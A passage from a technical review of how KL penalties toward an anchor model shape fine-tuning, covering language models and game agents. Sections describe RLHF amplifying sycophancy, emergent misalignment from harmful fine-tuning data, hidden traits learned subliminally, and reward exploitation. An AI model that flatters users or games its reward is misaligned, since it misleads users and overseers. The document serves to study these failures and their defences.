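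| Runs without KL in *The Choice of Divergence* | No | Pass@k falls |
| Search agent trained by Zhai and colleagues | Yes, towards the starting model | 10 gained, 2 lost on search questions |

Yao and colleagues' analysis also leaves out the penalty and still predicts that coverage can shrink. The runs in the table differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot show how much a penalty helps or hurts. They do rule out the idea that coverage shrinks only because a penalty holds the agent near its anchor.

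The formula for the best policy also implies that when only correct answers earn a reward, perfect training can only raise the success rate on each training problem, whatever the value of β. The penalty can limit how much a model gains, but it doesn't make the model fail on problems that the anchor could solve. Those losses must have other causes, such as limited sampling, habits that spread from one problem to another, or too much training on problems the model already solves.

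It is harder to tell why trained models fail to solve problems that the original model could not. In Manufactoria, ordinary training would have stalled even with no penalty. In ProRL, the penalty was probably too weak to prevent many gains, since the recipe in *Scaling Up RL* used a tiny coefficient and moved the anchor. In both cases, the original model seems to have mattered mainly as a starting point and a source of exploration. A stronger penalty towards a fixed anchor could still block gains, but before-and-after comparisons do not test this unless they also vary the penalty.

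These results, which mostly come from small open models, also do not establish a limit for reinforcement learning in general. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science, as computer scientist Scott Aaronson described that month in *The Mathocalypse*. In December, an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question in mathematics, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras. The companies have not published the training recipes for these models, so outsiders cannot tell whether training used an anchor, which model served as one, or how often the original model would have found the same proofs.

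## Whether the anchor's flaws survive fine-tuning

Whether a flaw in the original model survives fine-tuning depends mostly on how the reward scores it. The original model may flatter its users, misjudge risks or give everyone the same few answers, and a penalty for moving away from that model might preserve these flaws. Counting solved problems before and after training does not show which of them remain.

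### Erased, diluted, kept or amplified

Suppose each response either shows a flaw or does not. Under the formula for the best policy, fine-tuning multiplies the odds of the flaw by

average of exp(reward/β) over the anchor's flawed responses / the same average over its other responses

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove an equivalent result. If an anchor shows a flaw in 20% of its responses and β is 0.1, there are four possible outcomes:

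| Reward for flawed responses, relative to the rest | Odds multiplied by | Flawed responses after training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 lower | 0.00005 | 0.001% | Erased |
| 0.05 lower | 0.61 | 13% | Diluted |
| Equal | 1 | 20% | Kept |
| 0.1 higher | 2.7 | 40% | Amplified |

Fine-tuning erases a flaw only if the reward scores flawed responses lower than others by an amount that is large relative to β. A reward that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem does not measure flattery, so even perfect training would leave flattery as common as before, unless flattering responses were also wrong more often.

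Because the formula averages exponentials, a few very high scores can outweigh a low average. Suppose that 99% of flawed responses earn 0 and 1% earn 1, while all other responses earn 0.5. If 20% of responses are flawed before training, training at β = 1 reduces that share to 13%. Training at β = 0.1 instead raises it to 27%, because the rare high scores dominate. Weakening the penalty can therefore make a flaw more common after training, even though flawed responses score far worse on average.

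Shapira and colleagues apply this analysis to sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Sycophancy often increases after training on human preferences. If people comparing responses tend to prefer agreement, the reward model learns to score it highly, and training then makes it more common. In the paper's experiments, higher rewards for agreement were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration.

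The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty for agreement from the reward. The penalty is just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above the base model's level, and it otherwise changes the result of training as little as possible. The agent can still be as sycophantic as its anchor.

### How an anchor skews a divided preference

People reasonably disagree on some questions, and a developer may want the model's answers to reflect that disagreement. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the usual penalty prevents this even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

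Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds that people prefer one answer to another equal the exponential of the difference in reward. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B by 60 to 40. The odds are 1.5, so the reward gap is log 1.5, or about 0.41. At β = 1, the best policy multiplies the anchor's odds by exp(0.41), which is 1.5. If the anchor gives A 90% of the time and B 10%, its odds are 9, and the final odds are 9 × 1.5 = 13.5. The trained model gives A about 93% of the time, which is more one-sided than either people's preferences or the anchor.

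The same calculation for other anchors and a weaker penalty gives the following shares for A:

| Anchor's share for A | Trained model at β = 1 | Trained model at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93.1% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 98.3% |
| 10% | 14.3% | 86.5% |

At β = 1, an anchor that favours B leaves the majority's answer at 14%. At β = 0.1, training overcomes the anchor's preference, but it pushes B's probability far below the 40% of people who prefer B. With an even-handed anchor, the majority answer's rise from 60% to 98.3% comes entirely from the reward, because dividing the reward gap by a small β enlarges it. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which an 80 to 20 preference becomes 99.9999% at β = 0.1.

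Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing KL with another divergence from the same broad family does not remove the anchor's influence. They call the effect a bias because the model does not reproduce the proportion of people who hold each view. They acknowledge that matching those proportions is a sensible goal only for questions without a single correct answer.

Their measurements on real models are harder to interpret. When they drew two responses to the same prompt from Llama-2-7B, the anchor usually assigned one of them almost all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect this is partly because a response's probability shrinks with every extra token. A lopsided ratio between two texts may therefore reflect their lengths rather than how likely the model is to express either opinion, since the same opinion can be worded in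 thousands of ways.

### Matching preferences without the anchor

To remove the bias, Xiao and colleagues looked for a penalty whose best policy would reproduce people's preferences exactly. They wrote this requirement as a differential equation, and its only useful solution was the negative logarithm of the agent's own probability. The objective becomes

expected reward − average of log agent(y)

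With an entropy bonus whose weight is fixed at 1, the best policy is proportional to exp(reward), so a 60 to 40 preference stays at 60 to 40, whatever the original model favoured.

Replacing the anchor with an entropy bonus can produce meaningless text, as in Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment task. With OPT-1.3B, a small language model, this method raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable each token is, from about 7 to 2,344. With the larger Llama-2-7B, perplexity rose only from 5.5 to 7.2.

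Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the matching rule only where the anchor's probability exceeds a threshold, and use the ordinary penalty elsewhere. With Llama-2-7B at β = 1, this lowered the divergence between the trained model's choices and the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57. However, average length rose from 108 tokens to 254, and perplexity from 4.8 to 5.6. The anchor still determines which text counts as meaningful, so a reasonable view that almost never appears in its output could fall below the threshold and receive the ordinary penalty. The test also compares the model with a reward model, not with people.

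Slocum and colleagues keep the anchor but control its influence separately. KL divergence is the difference between two quantities, a cross-entropy that measures how unlikely the anchor finds the agent's responses, and the agent's own entropy. They give the cross-entropy a weight of β and the entropy a weight of α. For two answers, the best policy then has

final odds = (anchor's odds)^(β/α) × (people's odds)^(1/α)

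Ordinary RLHF sets α equal to β. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the anchor that favours A by 90 to 10 produces a model that gives A 65% of the time, close to the 60% of people who prefer it. Setting β to zero would give exactly 60% but would also bring back the problem with meaningless text. Slocum and colleagues found that quality declined when α was large and that a compromise worked best in practice.

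### Tracing biases to the pretrained model

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether a model's biases come from pretraining or from instruction data, using a method they call cross-tuning. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three random seeds per combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Models should show similar biases when they share the source of those biases, whether that is the pretrained model or the instruction dataset.

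The pretrained model mattered more than the instruction data. Models fine-tuned from different pretrained models were on average 12% further apart in their pattern of biases than models fine-tuned from the same one. Models fine-tuned on different instruction data were 4% further apart than models fine-tuned on the same data. The pretrained model also mattered more in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned. On a standard clustering score that runs from −1 to 1, however, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.10 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.03, so neither factor explains most of the variation.

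Fine-tuning also changed the flaws. Before it, T5 and OLMo had almost no belief bias on valid arguments, so the believability of a conclusion hardly affected whether they accepted the logic. After each model's original instruction tuning, T5's bias was 0.50 and OLMo's was −0.32, on a scale from −1 to 1. Most of the cross-tuned models kept the direction of bias associated with their ancestor. Pretraining therefore seems to have influenced the direction of a bias that fine-tuning brought out. This fits the earlier finding in *Instructed to Bias* (2023) that instruction tuning and RLHF generally increase cognitive biases.

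Cross-tuning used supervised training with no KL penalty. The biases therefore passed through the starting weights, and the experiment did not measure how much a penalty would add. The two main models differ in size and architecture as well as pretraining data. Pretraining the same model on different text would isolate the effect of the data, but Itzhak and colleagues considered this too expensive. They also updated only a small set of added weights, which may have preserved more of the original behaviour than full fine-tuning would.

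### When the reward model shares the bias

A reward can correct an anchor's flaw only if it does not share the flaw. Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that the reward model keeps some of the language model's leanings. The researchers used ten leading reward models, each based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, to score single-word answers to 54 prompts about values.

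When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while a Llama-based one scored "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across the ten models, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The difference had a medium effect size and also appeared in the word probabilities of the pretrained models. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings and found that the bias persisted.

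If a developer uses one family of models for both the anchor and the reward, both can have the same preference. The formula then multiplies the anchor's odds by a factor that favours the same outputs, which amplifies the preference. The size of this effect is unknown because Christian and colleagues measured the scores of reward models, not the behaviour of agents trained on them. A preference for "Freedom" over "Love" is not necessarily a flaw, but training could amplify an inherited factual error or prejudice in the same way.

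### Narrow output inherited from an instructed model

Reduced variety is the inherited flaw that has been measured in the most detail. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measures it at each stage of training for Olmo 3, a seven-billion-parameter model whose developers released its intermediate checkpoints. The Think version first learned from the reasoning of two other models. The Instruct version started from the model that stage produced and learned from a broader mix of sources. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning, while a third version, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning.

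| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left, as a share of the base model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety before reinforcement learning and regained very little. Its reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, so the penalty cannot explain the poor recovery. A narrow starting model samples few unusual answers, which leaves training with little variety to reinforce. A penalty for moving away from the narrow model would probably have made recovery even harder.

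The Instruct version's supervised training started from Think's narrowed checkpoint and recovered about 40% of the lost diversity on a typical task. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to Instruct's more varied data, although retraining a narrowed model may also have contributed. Preference training then removed much of the regained diversity.

Some of the lost diversity was not worth keeping. Wrong answers can differ in many ways, and RL-Zero models solved only 50% to 61% of grade-school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, the share of the drop in diversity that remained was 57% to 64% for mathematics, 83% for following precise instructions, and under 10% for one of the coding tests. The rest of the drop came mostly from the model no longer making such varied mistakes.

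### Narrow output caused by the training signal

If the anchor is narrow, the agent already lacks variety when reinforcement learning begins, and changing β does not restore it among equally rewarded answers. Training can also remove variety when one acceptable answer scores slightly higher than another, and a larger β reduces that loss.

Fine-tuning can worsen a flaw that the anchor already has. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a random person, and it chose the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. They rewarded all correctly formatted answers equally, so perfect training would have left the relative probabilities of the names unchanged. Ordinary DPO instead made the answers even less varied. Training runs in earlier experiments also collapsed despite equal rewards.

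The researchers then changed which responses DPO treated as preferred. They paired an unusual good response, marked as preferred, with a common poor one. When all valid answers scored equally, they marked rare ones as preferred over common ones. The new method produced up to 30% more variety than the original model and up to 46% more than DPO with fresh samples. It still used DPO's loss with a reference model and β = 0.1, so an anchor did not prevent the agent from becoming more varied once the training signal favoured variety.

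*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies a form of self-distillation in which a copy of the model is shown a correct solution and then guides the model token by token. The copy favours responses that resemble the solution it was shown, which is usually of a common type. The resulting objective can therefore amplify the anchor's preferences even among equally correct answers.

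In a toy task with two equally rewarded regions, GRPO with any KL penalty covered both regions, while self-distillation collapsed to the one the starting policy slightly favoured, at every penalty strength tested. Qwen3-1.7B, trained with self-distillation to find paths through graphs, did well with one attempt but gained little from more, and it failed completely on graphs that required less common routes. In this case the teacher's feedback amplified the flaw, and the penalty was too weak to counteract it.

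### The anchor's virtues

An anchor also preserves good habits that the reward doesn't measure. If an anchor refuses dangerous requests 99.9% of the time and flatters users 99.9% of the time, an agent that completely abandons either habit diverges from it by at least 6.9 nats on the relevant prompts, so the penalty is the same whether the change removes a virtue or a flaw.

This is why developers use the penalty to limit reward exploitation, which *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) both name as one of its purposes. The summarisation experiments described earlier show what can happen when the penalty is too weak. It works best when the anchor rarely produces the exploit. It gives little protection against sycophancy, because many anchors are already sycophantic often enough for a small reward gap to amplify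 the behaviour.

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a KL penalty can protect good behaviour during supervised fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers in four fields, with and without a KL penalty for diverging from the original model. Another language model judged the fine-tuned models' answers, and the table gives the percentage it classed as misaligned.

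| Training data | General questions: no penalty | General questions: KL penalty | Questions in the same field: no penalty | Questions in the same field: KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty reduced general misalignment by more than 90% in every case, and the model's answers also became more coherent. But it weakened the behaviour that the data directly taught, which is welcome when the data are harmful. A company that offers fine-tuning, however, wants customers to be able to teach its models new things.

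### The cost in learning

To measure how much the penalty hinders learning, Kaczér and colleagues wrote algebra problems in which the usual symbols had new meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for another operation. Without the penalty, the model solved 30% to 38% of each of the three altered types of problem. With the penalty, it solved 0% or 1%, no better than before training. On problems with ordinary symbols, the model solved 48% with the penalty and 37% without it.

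The penalty did not block all new learning. On questions about passages in Faroese, accuracy rose from zero to 45% with the penalty and 42% without it. The penalized model probably learned this task but not the altered algebra because the Faroese answers appear in the passage, so the original model can give them reasonable probability, while the altered algebra contradicts something it treats as nearly certain. In a reinforcement learning test on grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 87.7% with the penalty and 90.7% without it. Most of the algebra and misalignment scores come from single runs at one penalty strength, and a weaker penalty might have let the model learn the new symbols.

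A more selective defence did better overall. Kaczér and colleagues added 5% to the training data, using ordinary examples to which a misaligned model assigned much lower probability than an aligned one did. On the legal data, this reduced general misalignment to 0.8% but left 21.7% of answers in the legal field misaligned, close to the 22.7% without any defence. The model also learned the altered algebra. Its answers were less coherent than with the KL penalty, but the extra data targeted the unwanted change rather than everything the model learned, as the penalty did.

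Another option is to vary the penalty during training. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a decaying KL penalty to stop a model from picking up hidden traits from apparently unrelated data. It studies how the penalty's timing and strength affect the balance between learning the task and suppressing the trait. Letting the penalty fade is risky, because Kaczér and colleagues cite evidence that emergent misalignment returns after only a little training without the penalty.

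### Whether flaws are locked in

The KL penalty does not lock in most of the anchor's flaws. If a flaw appears in 20% of the anchor's responses, an agent can eliminate it while diverging from the anchor by only 0.22 nats. Even a flaw in 99% of responses falls to 1% if flawed responses receive a reward 9.2 × β lower, where β is the penalty's weight. That difference is 0.92 at β = 0.1 and 0.009 at β = 0.001. With the weak penalties common in reasoning training, a reward that reliably detects the flaw should therefore be able to remove it.

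The phrase fits better when the flaw doesn't affect the reward, or when the reward model has the same flaw, as it might if it was built from the same pretrained model. It also fits when the flaw is so common that training rarely samples a better response to reinforce. In that case, removing the penalty would not help, but demonstrations of the missing behaviour could.

None of these experiments shows a penalty alone preserving a flaw that the reward discouraged. Itzhak and colleagues found that biases followed the pretrained model without any penalty, and Think's output stayed narrow without one. The altered algebra experiment shows that a penalty can block a change the training data clearly require, so it could presumably also block the correction of a near-universal flaw. But in that experiment the penalty blocked the learning of a new skill, and the original model's use of ordinary symbols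 was not a mistake.

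## Game-playing agents anchored to human play

Games make it easier to see what a human anchor does to an agent. Match results measure strength directly, and online servers hold millions of human games. Researchers can use these records to train a model of human play and to check how often an agent picks the move a person chose. Some game agents have learned without any human data, so researchers can compare them with agents anchored to human play. Language models don't allow this comparison because they all start from human text.

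### Search that stays close to human play

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced piKL, a method for the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and reveal their orders at the same time. An army often needs a neighbour's support to win a fight, so players have to cooperate even though only one can win outright. In the "no-press" version used in the paper, players cannot talk and have to infer each other's intentions from their moves.

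piKL does not fine-tune a policy. It applies the penalty while the agent is choosing its move:

1. A network learns to imitate people from records of their games. This network is the anchor.
2. On each turn, the anchor proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player, where an action is a full set of orders.
3. A second network, also trained on human games, estimates how well each player would do after any combination of these actions.
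4. The search simulates the turn many times. In each round every player samples an action, and the search updates Q(a), the average value of action a against whatever the others chose.
5. After each round, every player's probabilities shift towards actions with a higher Q, at a price of λ per nat of divergence from the anchor.
6. The agent plays from its average policy over all the rounds.

After many rounds, the policy in step 5 approaches

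anchor(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z

which is the earlier formula for the best policy, with λ in place of β. The difference is that Q depends on the other players, who face the same kind of penalty. The search therefore looks for an equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing policy alone once the penalty is counted.

Suppose people choose action A twelve times as often as action B, but B would add 0.02 to the player's expected share of the game. At λ = 0.1, A remains about ten times as likely as B. At λ = 0.01, the player picks B 38% of the time, and at λ = 0.001 it almost always picks B.

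Jacob and colleagues tested several values of λ on 226 games that the anchor had not seen. They also had each agent play 700 games against six copies of the anchor, where an agent as strong as its opponents would score one seventh, or 14.3%.

| λ | Accuracy in predicting people's orders | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (the anchor alone) | High | 14.3% |
| 0.1 | About the same as the anchor | 1.4 times the anchor's |
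| 0.001 | About 6% better than at λ = 0 | About 5% better than at λ = 0 |
| 0 (search with no penalty) | Low | High |

This is an unusually clean test of the penalty because all the search agents, including the one with no penalty, took their candidate actions from the same human-trained network and used the same value estimates. Changing λ involved no training, so starting weights did not affect the comparison.

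### Why a mild anchor raised the score

The agent at λ = 0.001 outscored the agent at λ = 0, even though a penalty normally reduces an agent's reward. This is probably because the penalty also applies to the simulated opponents, which improves the agent's forecasts of them.

Suppose an attack gains three points if a neighbour supports it and loses two if not. Search without a penalty for departing from human play might settle on an equilibrium in which the neighbour helps 80% of the time, so the attack gains two points on average. If human players help only 20% of the time, the attack loses one point on average. A search that keeps the neighbour's expected behaviour close to human habits would not choose the attack.

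The value network may matter too. It learned from human games, so its estimates are probably less reliable in positions that people rarely reach. The penalty steers the search away from those positions.

Playing against six copies of the anchor favours an agent whose forecasts stay near the anchor, because those forecasts are almost right by construction. Jacob and colleagues also tried a mixed pool of eight agents, some imitating people and others searching for equilibria. piKL at λ = 0.001 scored 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for the best search agent without a penalty. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the lead is suggestive but small.

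### Moving away from the anchor and towards people

In chess and Go, the researchers used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising sequences of moves and uses a network to suggest which moves to examine first. The search already behaves much like maximising value under a KL penalty towards that network. One of its settings controls the strength of the penalty, so the researchers only needed a network trained on human games and a suitable value for that setting.

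For chess they used Maia, a set of networks that each imitate Lichess players of a given rating, each trained on roughly ten million games. For Go they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games. The table shows how often each agent's first choice matched the human move.

| Players predicted | Anchor alone | Search, best setting | Search, weakest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
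| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

The gains in predicting people were small but real, since the standard errors were about 0.1 points. The gains in strength were large, and some settings won more than 90% of games against the anchor while still predicting people better than it did.

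An agent can therefore become more human by moving away from a model of humans. Strong players calculate ahead, and a network that only imitates their moves misses some of the moves they find. The Maia network for players rated 1900 plays hundreds of rating points below the people it imitates. Search corrects part of this weakness, and it improves prediction more for higher-rated players. Cohen and colleagues warned that an agent could stay close to the model while drifting far from people. Here, a moderate penalty for departing from the model let search correct some of the model's errors and bring the agent closer to people. When the penalty was too weak, search also replaced choices that people make.

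Jacob and colleagues did not play these agents against people, so they inferred the gain in strength from matches against the anchor.

### Diplodocus and a range of opponents

piKL assumes one λ for everybody. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, found that search worked better when each simulated player drew a new λ at random in every round. They called this version DiL-piKL. A high λ represents a player who follows habit, and a low one represents a player who calculates.

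The range of λ matters because, with a single λ, the odds of a mistake fall exponentially with the score it loses. Suppose two actions are equally common under the anchor, but one scores 0.05 lower. If λ is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001, players choose the worse action about 10% of the time, the same rate as with a single λ of 0.022. If the worse action scores 0.2 lower instead, the mixture still predicts the mistake 3% of the time, while the single λ predicts it about once in 8,000 turns. Real players do sometimes blunder badly, so an agent that rules this out will misjudge them.

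The agent itself plays with a λ at the bottom of the range. Its opponents do not know that they face an unusually calculating player, so the search models everyone, including the agent, as a draw from the same population. Once the agent has predicted what the others will do, it gains by responding to their habits instead of copying them. Diplodocus, the agent built on this method, used the four values of λ above for the simulated players but chose its own moves at λ = 0.0001. On the first turn it used 0.01 instead, which made its openings more varied and more like human play.

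Bakhtin and colleagues also used DiL-piKL during training. Diplodocus learned to estimate values and propose moves through self-play, with a penalty for moving away from a fixed human anchor. Of the two versions they trained, Diplodocus-Low assumed a lower range of λ than Diplodocus-High.

They then ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one of four agents and six people, all anonymous, and each agent played 50 games. The ranking covers the 43 participants, including the agents, who played at least five games.

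| Agent | Training | Rank by Elo | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a human anchor | 1 | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a human anchor | 3 | 26% |
| BRBot | Best response to the human imitator | 6 | 23% |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 32 | 13% |

The tournament scores have standard errors of three or four points, so they do not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or even BRBot. Its lead over DORA is much clearer. Three expert players who reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which all picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

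Another comparison separates the effect of starting from the anchor from the effect of the penalty. The agent DNVI started from networks trained on human games but then learned by self-play with no penalty. In a mixed population of agents it scored 15%, hardly more than DORA's 13%, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. DNVI's moves also became less human as training went on. Even when all the agents used the same search at test time, DNVI and DORA scored far lower than Diplodocus-High and were far worse at predicting people. In this game, a lasting penalty kept the agent compatible with people, but human starting weights alone did not.

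### Conventions that self-play does not find

DORA reached superhuman strength in a two-player version of Diplomacy without human data, and it did very well in the full game when the other six players were copies of itself. But it played badly with people, and Jacob and colleagues found that its top-ranked order matched the human one only 29.1% of the time.

In a two-player zero-sum game, one side wins exactly what the other loses. If the game is balanced, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average against any opponent, human or machine. Self-play with enough computing power can in principle find such a strategy, and the reward doesn't need to include anything about human behaviour.

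That guarantee does not hold when agents must cooperate. Driving on the left and driving on the right both work, and agents that train only with each other may settle on either. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest case, since agents that had to invent a way of communicating would almost certainly not arrive at English, even with infinite computing power. A human anchor supplies the convention that local people use, which a reward for winning or arriving safely does not specify.

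Besides limiting exploitation of a flawed reward, the anchor to human play selects among policies that would all earn a high reward with suitable partners. This second benefit is not among those that matter in most language-model training.

### Human data in two-player games

The best-known case of dropping human data is DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. Quanta Magazine (2017) described how early versions of AlphaGo first imitated 100,000 games by top amateurs and then played against themselves. AlphaGo Zero skipped the imitation and began with random moves. It beat an earlier version that had beaten a champion by 100 games to 0. In a blog post quoted by Scientific American, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and David Silver called the new method more powerful because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

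The comparison between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo shows that learning Go does not require human data, but it is weak evidence of how much such data limits an agent, because AlphaGo Zero also replaced several neural networks with one. The match also did not test a penalty for departing from human play, because human games had shaped AlphaGo mainly through its initial training.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, did use such a penalty. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, started each agent as an imitator of human players and penalised it during reinforcement learning whenever its action probabilities differed from the imitator's. They added the uses of human data one at a time, in a simplified setting with one map and one match-up:

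| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitator | 1,020 |
| The same, with a KL penalty towards the imitator | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 |

The agent trained without human data rated below the game's own "very easy" computer opponent, which rated 418. An agent that started from the imitator and trained without a penalty rated only 84 points higher than the imitator itself. Adding the penalty raised the rating by another 380 points, enough to win about 90% of games against the version without it.

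The reason for this is exploration. It cannot be conventions, because two-player StarCraft is zero-sum. An agent that already fights well with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, and random variation will almost never produce the thousands of correct steps that make aircraft worthwhile. Such strategies soon disappear in training unless the penalty keeps them in use long enough for the agent to learn to win with them.

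The anchor did not cap the agent's strength either. The imitator alone rated above 84% of ranked human players, and the final agent rated above 99.8%.

OpenAI's VPT, a 2022 Minecraft agent, first learned to imitate people from online videos. During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty towards the frozen imitator replaced the usual entropy bonus. In Minecraft, an entropy bonus mostly encourages random key presses and mouse movements, which hardly ever produce a useful tool because crafting one takes a long chain of steps. The KL penalty keeps the agent trying things that people do, such as cutting down trees and digging for ore.

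More recent work suggests that other aids to exploration can replace human data. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for an online strategy game in which each player tries to find and capture the opponent's base under fog of war. The agent's reward depended only on whether it won or lost, and it trained only against its current self. An earlier agent by two of the same researchers had imitated expert games and reached the top 25 of the public leaderboard. The new agent used no human data, ranked first in ten consecutive weekly standings, and beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Training took seven days on four GPUs.

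Plain self-play did not work at first, however, because a random agent on a full-size map almost never finds the enemy base, which left nothing to reinforce. The researchers first placed the two bases two to six steps apart and widened the gap over five stages, much as easier puzzles got training started in Manufactoria. They kept an entropy bonus to stop the agent from narrowing its behaviour too early. Replacing the bonus with a term that pulled the agent towards hand-written strategies did not improve results.

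### A reference that helps self-play converge

DeepNash, DeepMind's 2022 agent for Stratego, had an anchor that contained no human play. Stratego is a two-player board wargame in which each side hides the identity of its pieces, so good play requires some unpredictability. Ordinary self-play can cycle in such games, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each new policy beats the last and none is best.

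DeepNash's training method, regularised Nash dynamics, penalises both players for moving away from a reference policy. The penalty damps the cycling until their policies converge. Those policies become the new reference, and the process repeats, much like a reference reset in a language model.

A small game shows why the reference has to move. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins 2 if both choose heads and 1 if both choose tails, and otherwise the second wins 1. At equilibrium both choose heads 40% of the time. Suppose the first reference is 50% for each player and one nat costs 1 point:

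| Reference updates | First player chooses heads | Second player chooses heads |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 48.9% | 39.1% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 35.4% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 39.0% |
| 6 | 39.8% | 40.9% |

If the reference were fixed, training would stop at the first update, well short of equilibrium. Moving the reference lets the players' strategies spiral in towards equilibrium as the original reference loses its influence. This is desirable here because the equilibrium does not depend on anyone's habits. In Diplomacy, it would defeat the purpose of the human anchor, which is to preserve habits that self-play would otherwise lose.

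DeepNash reached an all-time top-three rank on the Gravon games platform. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports vastly superhuman play for a few thousand dollars, after earlier projects costing millions had failed to match the top human players. Its agent also used no human data. According to Straka and colleagues, the agent learned with magnetic mirror descent, which can combine an entropy bonus with a KL penalty towards the agent's own previous policy. Straka's team left out the KL penalty in Generals.io and found that training stayed stable, so even this kind of anchor is not always necessary.

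### Driving among people

Later work extended the Diplomacy approach to simulated driving, where a car also has to fit in with what other drivers expect. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) trained agents through self-play with a KL penalty for diverging from a policy cloned from human drivers, but a slow simulator limited training to 140 million steps.

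*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) measures how much human data the anchor needs, using 20 billion training steps. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching its destination and lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road. It started from random weights and collected all its experience by self-play, so the cloned driver affected it only through the anchor penalty. The researchers tested each agent in 10,000 unseen traffic scenes where the other road users followed recorded human paths. In the table, SMART is an imitation model trained on the full Waymo dataset.

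| Human driving data | Scenes with a collision that was the agent's fault | Scenes where the agent left the road | Collision rate among copies of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
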